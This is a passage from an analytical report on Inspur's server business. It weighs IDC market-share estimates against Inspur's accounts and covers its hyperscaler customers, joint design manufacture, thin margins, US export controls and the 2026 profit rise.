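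The shipment figures weakly support this idea. Inspur sold 1.31 million units in 2025, an average of about 327,000 a quarter. Lenovo ranked first in x86 shipments in the second quarter of 2026 with 286,000, so IDC must have counted fewer than that for Inspur. Excluding the price of chips would lower Inspur's revenue in IDC's figures but not its number of servers. But Inspur may have sold fewer machines that quarter, and its own total includes ARM servers and possibly storage systems and switches.

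### How much the gap changes Inspur's world share

IDC's figures are a better basis for a ranking than Inspur's accounts because IDC applies one method to every vendor. Replacing only Inspur's figure with one from its accounts could count sales that IDC leaves out for other vendors. The substitution is still a useful test of how much the fall in Inspur's share depends on IDC's estimate.

| Inspur's share of world server revenue | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
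|---|---|---|
| IDC's revenue for Inspur | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| Server revenue from Inspur's accounts | about 5.1% | about 4.0% |

Inspur's share fell by about a third according to IDC's figures and by about a fifth according to Inspur's own accounts, so the fall is more certain than its size. For the second quarter alone, even the fall is uncertain, because Inspur's accounts imply a share of about 4.0% in both years. The accounts would also put Inspur fourth in the second quarter of 2026, ahead of HPE, instead of fifth.

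The upper limit on Inspur's share of all servers sold in China depends on the same estimate. For the first half of 2026, using the figure from Inspur's accounts instead of IDC's would raise that limit from 17.6% to about 25%.

### Inspur's place in AI servers worldwide

IDC ranked Inspur first in the world for AI servers in the first half of 2020, with 16.4% of the market. IDC also named Inspur the leader for 2021, in a market that included storage. No later world ranking of AI server vendors appears to be public, so no published figure supports a claim that Inspur leads this market today.

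Inspur's total revenue limits how large its current share can be. In the second quarter of 2026, vendors sold $114.9 billion of accelerated servers worldwide. IDC credits Inspur with $4.0 billion, which would be 3.5% of that market even if all of it came from accelerated servers. Using the server revenue from Inspur's accounts instead raises the maximum only to about 6%.

The real share must be lower because Inspur also sells ordinary servers. If AI servers bring in about 35% of its revenue, as 前瞻网 estimates, its share was about 1% using IDC's figures and about 2% using the accounts. Dell's revenue grew by $13.9 billion in a year, mainly because of AI server orders, according to IDC. That increase is about twice Inspur's entire server revenue, even on the higher measure. Inspur almost certainly no longer leads the world in AI servers.

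## Sales to Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent, and demand after ChatGPT

Four customers accounted for 69% of Inspur's revenue in 2025. Inspur does not name them, but brokerage analysts think its main buyers are Chinese companies that run very large data centres (hyperscalers), such as Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance. Inspur designs servers jointly with its large customers, which brings in very large orders at very low margins.

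### How joint design manufacture works

In joint design manufacture (JDM), Inspur develops a server with one customer for that customer's own workload, then builds it in volume, whereas most server makers offer a catalogue of standard models. Inspur Information described JDM in 2021 as linking demand, development, production and delivery. The times below are the company's own figures, from its 2024 annual report.

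1. The customer explains what the servers will run, and the two companies agree on a specification.
2. Inspur designs the machine from a common platform and interchangeable modules, using a digital prototype. It says that average development time has fallen from 18 months to seven, and that the fastest projects produce a sample three months after the request.
3. Inspur's planning system combines data from suppliers and major customers. It takes eight hours to plan purchases, six to plan production and three to schedule parts for the production line.
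4. Inspur builds the servers in a network of 11 factories, which one system manages to a common standard.
5. Inspur delivers an order in five to seven days, compared with 15 days before. Its record is 10,000 cloud servers in eight hours.

The delivery times presumably apply to designs that are already in production, since a new design takes months.

JDM suits buyers of tens of thousands of machines because they can spread the cost of a design. If a custom design cost 20 million yuan, it would add 40,000 yuan to each server in an order of 500, nearly a third of Inspur's average revenue per unit in 2025, but only 400 yuan to each in an order of 50,000. Small savings also add up at that scale. Leaving out parts that draw 10 watts in each server would save 500 kilowatts across 50,000 servers.

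### Few customers and thin margins

浪潮信息's annual reports for 2024 and 2025 give the sales to each of the five largest customers, but identify them only by number.

| Customer, by size | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest | 36.2 billion yuan (31.5%) | 64.9 billion yuan (39.4%) |
| Second | 25.1 billion yuan (21.8%) | 18.9 billion yuan (11.5%) |
| Third | 10.8 billion yuan (9.4%) | 15.4 billion yuan (9.3%) |
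| Fourth | 10.3 billion yuan (8.9%) | 15.3 billion yuan (9.3%) |
| Fifth | 2.8 billion yuan (2.4%) | 3.0 billion yuan (1.8%) |
| All five | 85.1 billion yuan (74.1%) | 117.5 billion yuan (71.3%) |

A row may refer to a different company in each year. Inspur became more dependent on its largest customer, but its sales to customers outside the top five also rose 59%, to 47.3 billion yuan.

Inspur's largest customer is big enough to bargain hard. A 1% price cut for that customer would have cost Inspur about 650 million yuan before tax in 2025, equal to 27% of its net profit. Inspur could pass little of that cost on to suppliers, because two of them provided 59.7% of its purchases.

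Inspur's margins by sales channel suggest that large orders are less profitable relative to revenue. The company divides its sales into "industry" and "regional" channels, which the tables do not define. Its five largest customers must buy mainly through the industry channel, because they bought almost six times as much as the whole regional channel sold. Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, was 3.71% in the industry channel and 12.25% in the regional channel. The regional channel brought in 12% of revenue but about 32% of gross profit.

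Inspur's overall gross margin fell from 10.0% in 2023 to 4.88% in 2025. 盖 and 邹 (2026), in *全年营收高速增长，AI软硬件产品全面升级*, mainly blamed higher prices for chips and other components. 刘 (2026), in *收入高增长，推出超节点支撑多Agent规模化落地*, expected the growing share of AI servers to keep pushing margins down. Both explanations could be right, because expensive accelerators raise a server's price without necessarily raising what Inspur earns for assembling it.

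Large orders also tie up cash. Inspur held 46.5 billion yuan of inventory at the end of 2025, more than half of its total assets. Operations used 7.5 billion yuan of cash in the first half of 2026, and liabilities rose from 73.64% to 77.20% of assets, according to *AI服务器需求爆发，浪潮信息上半年净利润大增270%，营收增5.22%* (张, 2026).

### What is documented about the internet companies

Public documents show that Inspur works with large internet companies, but not how much each one buys. In its 2024 annual report, Inspur said that many leading internet companies had installed its liquid-cooled products in bulk, but it did not name them. It also said that it led work on Scorpio, a rack server standard that Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent began developing in 2011. In its 2021 release, Inspur claimed to have ranked first worldwide in public cloud servers for ten consecutive quarters, but it did not give its market share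 or list its customers.

Articles about Inspur often say it supplies about 90% of the AI servers at Baidu, Alibaba and Tencent. The claim usually appears without a date, a unit or the number of servers each company bought, so readers cannot trace it to a measurement. Inspur did not include the claim among the market positions listed in its 2024 annual report, and the claim is not evidence of Inspur's position in 2026.

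The customer table cannot confirm the claim either, even if the largest customers are these companies, because it only gives each customer's share of Inspur's sales. The claim is about how much of each customer's purchases came from Inspur, which also depends on the customer's total spending on servers. If the largest customer spent 100 billion yuan on servers in 2025, Inspur supplied 65% of them by value, but if it spent 200 billion, Inspur supplied 32%.

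The table fits the common assumption. Four customers each bought more than 15 billion yuan of goods in 2025 and the fifth bought only 3 billion, which matches a market with four very large internet companies. But other organisations could also place orders of that size. A broker's note summarised in 中财网's *浪潮信息半年报超预期 AI算力放量在即* (2026) described Inspur as closely tied to the internet giants' expansion abroad, and pointed to Alibaba Cloud's new data centres in France and Malaysia. The summary mentions no contract between Inspur and Alibaba Cloud, so the link is the broker's inference.

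### Demand after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Inspur's revenue fell the following year and took off only in 2024.

| Period | Revenue | Change from a year earlier | Net profit | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 69.6 billion yuan | – | 2.09 billion yuan | – |
| 2023 | 65.9 billion yuan | −5.4% | 1.78 billion yuan | 10.0% |
| 2024 | 114.8 billion yuan | +74.2% | 2.29 billion yuan | 6.8% |
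| 2025 | 164.8 billion yuan | +43.3% | 2.41 billion yuan | 4.9% |
| First half of 2026 | 84.4 billion yuan | +5.2% | 2.95 billion yuan | about 8.7% |

In August 2023, the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. About $1 billion was for roughly 100,000 A800 accelerators due that year, and the other $4 billion was for chips to be delivered in 2024. A server maker earns revenue from such orders only when it sells servers containing the chips, and some of these chips may have gone to Inspur's competitors.

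Inspur's balance sheet supports the later date. Customers had prepaid 1.9 billion yuan at the end of 2023, compared with 11.3 billion a year later. Inventory more than doubled in 2024, from 19.1 billion yuan to 40.6 billion. Customers can place orders without a deposit, so low prepayments do not rule out a large order book at the end of 2023. But most of the sales came late. Inspur's revenue in the second half of 2024 was 72.7 billion yuan, more than in all of 2023.

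The industry channel accounted for 96% of the revenue increase in 2024. Inspur sold almost the same number of units as in 2023, so the growth came from more expensive machines, which is consistent with a shift to AI servers. About half of the increase came from abroad, where revenue rose from 9.5 billion yuan to 34.1 billion, so the growth does not reflect only AI spending inside China. Some of the foreign sales may have been for Chinese companies' data centres abroad, but Inspur does not say who the buyers were.

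Inspur's revenue grew fastest in the first quarter of 2025, by 165%, but its gross profit grew by only 13%. According to 浪潮信息's report for the quarter, the cost of sales rose by 179%, which cut gross margin from 8.1% to 3.4%. For the whole of 2025, revenue rose by 43.25% and net profit by 5.20%.

### How US export controls affected these orders

The US Commerce Department has restricted Inspur's business through chip rules, which limit the accelerators anyone may sell to China, and through the Entity List, which restricts sales to particular companies.

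The US chip rules of October 2022 required a licence for accelerators that combined high computing performance with fast connections to other chips, which stopped ordinary sales of Nvidia's A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia then offered China the A800, a version of the A100 with slower connections, and the internet companies ordered it in 2023. In October 2023 the US Commerce Department removed the test based on connection speed and set new limits on computing performance. The A800 then needed a licence too, which disrupted the orders due in 2024. Nvidia replaced it with the H20, which has much less computing power.

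Inspur's revenue rose by 74% in 2024 despite the rules. The rules may have limited the increase, but Inspur's accounts do not give the value of orders it could not fill.

The supply of H20s became uncertain in 2025. The US government began requiring a licence for them in April, then said in July that it would allow sales. At the end of July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security backdoors in the chip, which Nvidia denied. Inspur's third-quarter revenue was 1.4% lower than a year earlier. The broker's note *存货和合同负债彰显下游高景气* (陈 and 刘, 2025) attributed the decline mainly to the backdoor affair.

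The Entity List requires suppliers to obtain a licence before selling US technology to the companies it names. The Commerce Department added Inspur Group, the parent company, in March 2023. The listed server maker was a separate legal entity, and the department did not name it then. In March 2025 it added six more companies:

- Inspur Electronic Information Industry, the listed server maker itself
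- Inspur (Beijing) Electronic Information Industry, a subsidiary of the listed company with 6.2 billion yuan of revenue in 2024
- Inspur Electronic Information (Hong Kong)
- Inspur (HK) Electronics
- Inspur Software
- Inspur Taiwan

The 2025 entries restrict the server maker directly, even for chips weak enough to be allowed under the general rules. In 2024, three suppliers each provided more than a fifth of its purchases. In 2025 only two did, and the third-largest provided 6.56%. Either the loss of access to a US chipmaker or a change in what customers ordered could have caused this.

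In its sustainability report for 2025, published in 2026, 浪潮信息 described restrictions under export control lists as a risk to its foreign sales and supply chain. It expected the restrictions to raise costs, but did not list lower revenue among the financial effects. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was 129.3 billion yuan, up 7.18%, so the listings had not stopped Inspur from trading on a large scale.

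A September 2025 rule extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by a company on the list, but the United States suspended the rule for a year from November 2025. If it is in force again in late 2026, the restrictions also cover subsidiaries at least half owned by the listed server maker. The Commerce Department updates the list often, and the current version shows each company's status.

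The chip rules still affect customers' orders. They contributed to the 44% fall in Nvidia's shipments to China in the first half of 2026.

### Why profit rose in 2026

Inspur made more profit in the first half of 2026 than in the whole of 2025, although revenue grew by only 5%. Net profit rose by 269.59% to 2.95 billion yuan, including 2.35 billion in the second quarter.

Net profit rose mostly because of higher margins. 东方财富网's *AI服务器市场高景气 浪潮信息上半年净利增近2.7倍* (2026) reported that the gross margin on servers rose by 4.41 percentage points. On server revenue of 78.1 billion yuan, that adds about 3.4 billion yuan to gross profit, more than the 2.2 billion yuan increase in net profit. Higher spending, including a 71% rise in research and development, offset some of the extra gross profit.

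One-off items, mostly gains on financial assets and liabilities, added another 533 million yuan after tax, according to Inspur's half-year report. Without them, profit still rose 260%.

Inspur attributed its expected profit growth to strong demand for servers, a broader product range and more value added per product, in the announcement reported by 每日经济新闻's *浪潮信息：预计2026年前三季度净利润同比增长156%~177%* (2026). It did not mention memory prices, which brokers considered a large part of the explanation. The note summarised by 中财网 in July argued that memory shortages had produced extra profit in the first half.

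Rising memory prices can increase profit because Inspur buys parts before it sells the servers. For example, if it buys memory for 20,000 yuan and the market price reaches 30,000 before it sells the server, it gains 10,000 yuan if the customer pays the new price. The gain disappears once Inspur has to replace its stock at 30,000, unless prices keep rising. If it had agreed a fixed price with the customer before buying the memory, it would lose money instead. Rising component prices could therefore have reduced margins in 2025 and increased them in 2026.

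The brokers' explanation could plausibly account for the 3.4 billion yuan, since Inspur began 2026 with 46.5 billion yuan of inventory and would have needed an average gain of about 7% on it. But Inspur does not publish how much of that inventory was memory or what it paid for the memory, so the actual gain is unknown.

Third-quarter results give some support to both explanations. Net profit fell by 58.23% from the second quarter, to 980 million yuan. 中财网's *浪潮信息Q3利润环比下滑但盈利质量跃升* (2026) summarises one broker's argument that gains on stock bought before prices rose had faded. 文 reported that profit excluding one-off items fell by less, 44.11%, so those items explain part of the drop.

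Gross margin was still 8.35%, 2.73 points higher than a year earlier. Another broker, summarised in 中财网's *浪潮信息三季度毛利率跃升* (2026), attributed the rise to sales of supernodes and to Inspur passing higher memory costs on to customers. This conflicts with 刘's expectation in April that more AI servers would mean lower margins. If margins stay near 8% after memory prices stop rising, supernode sales will be the better explanation.

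Inspur is also exposed to a fall in memory prices. It held 52.7 billion yuan of inventory at the end of June 2026. If prices drop before it sells the servers, and customers demand the lower price, Inspur will lose money on the memory it still holds, after gaining in early 2026. Customers had prepaid 28.4 billion yuan by the end of June, 45% more than at the end of 2025, which suggests that buyers were already waiting for much of that inventory.
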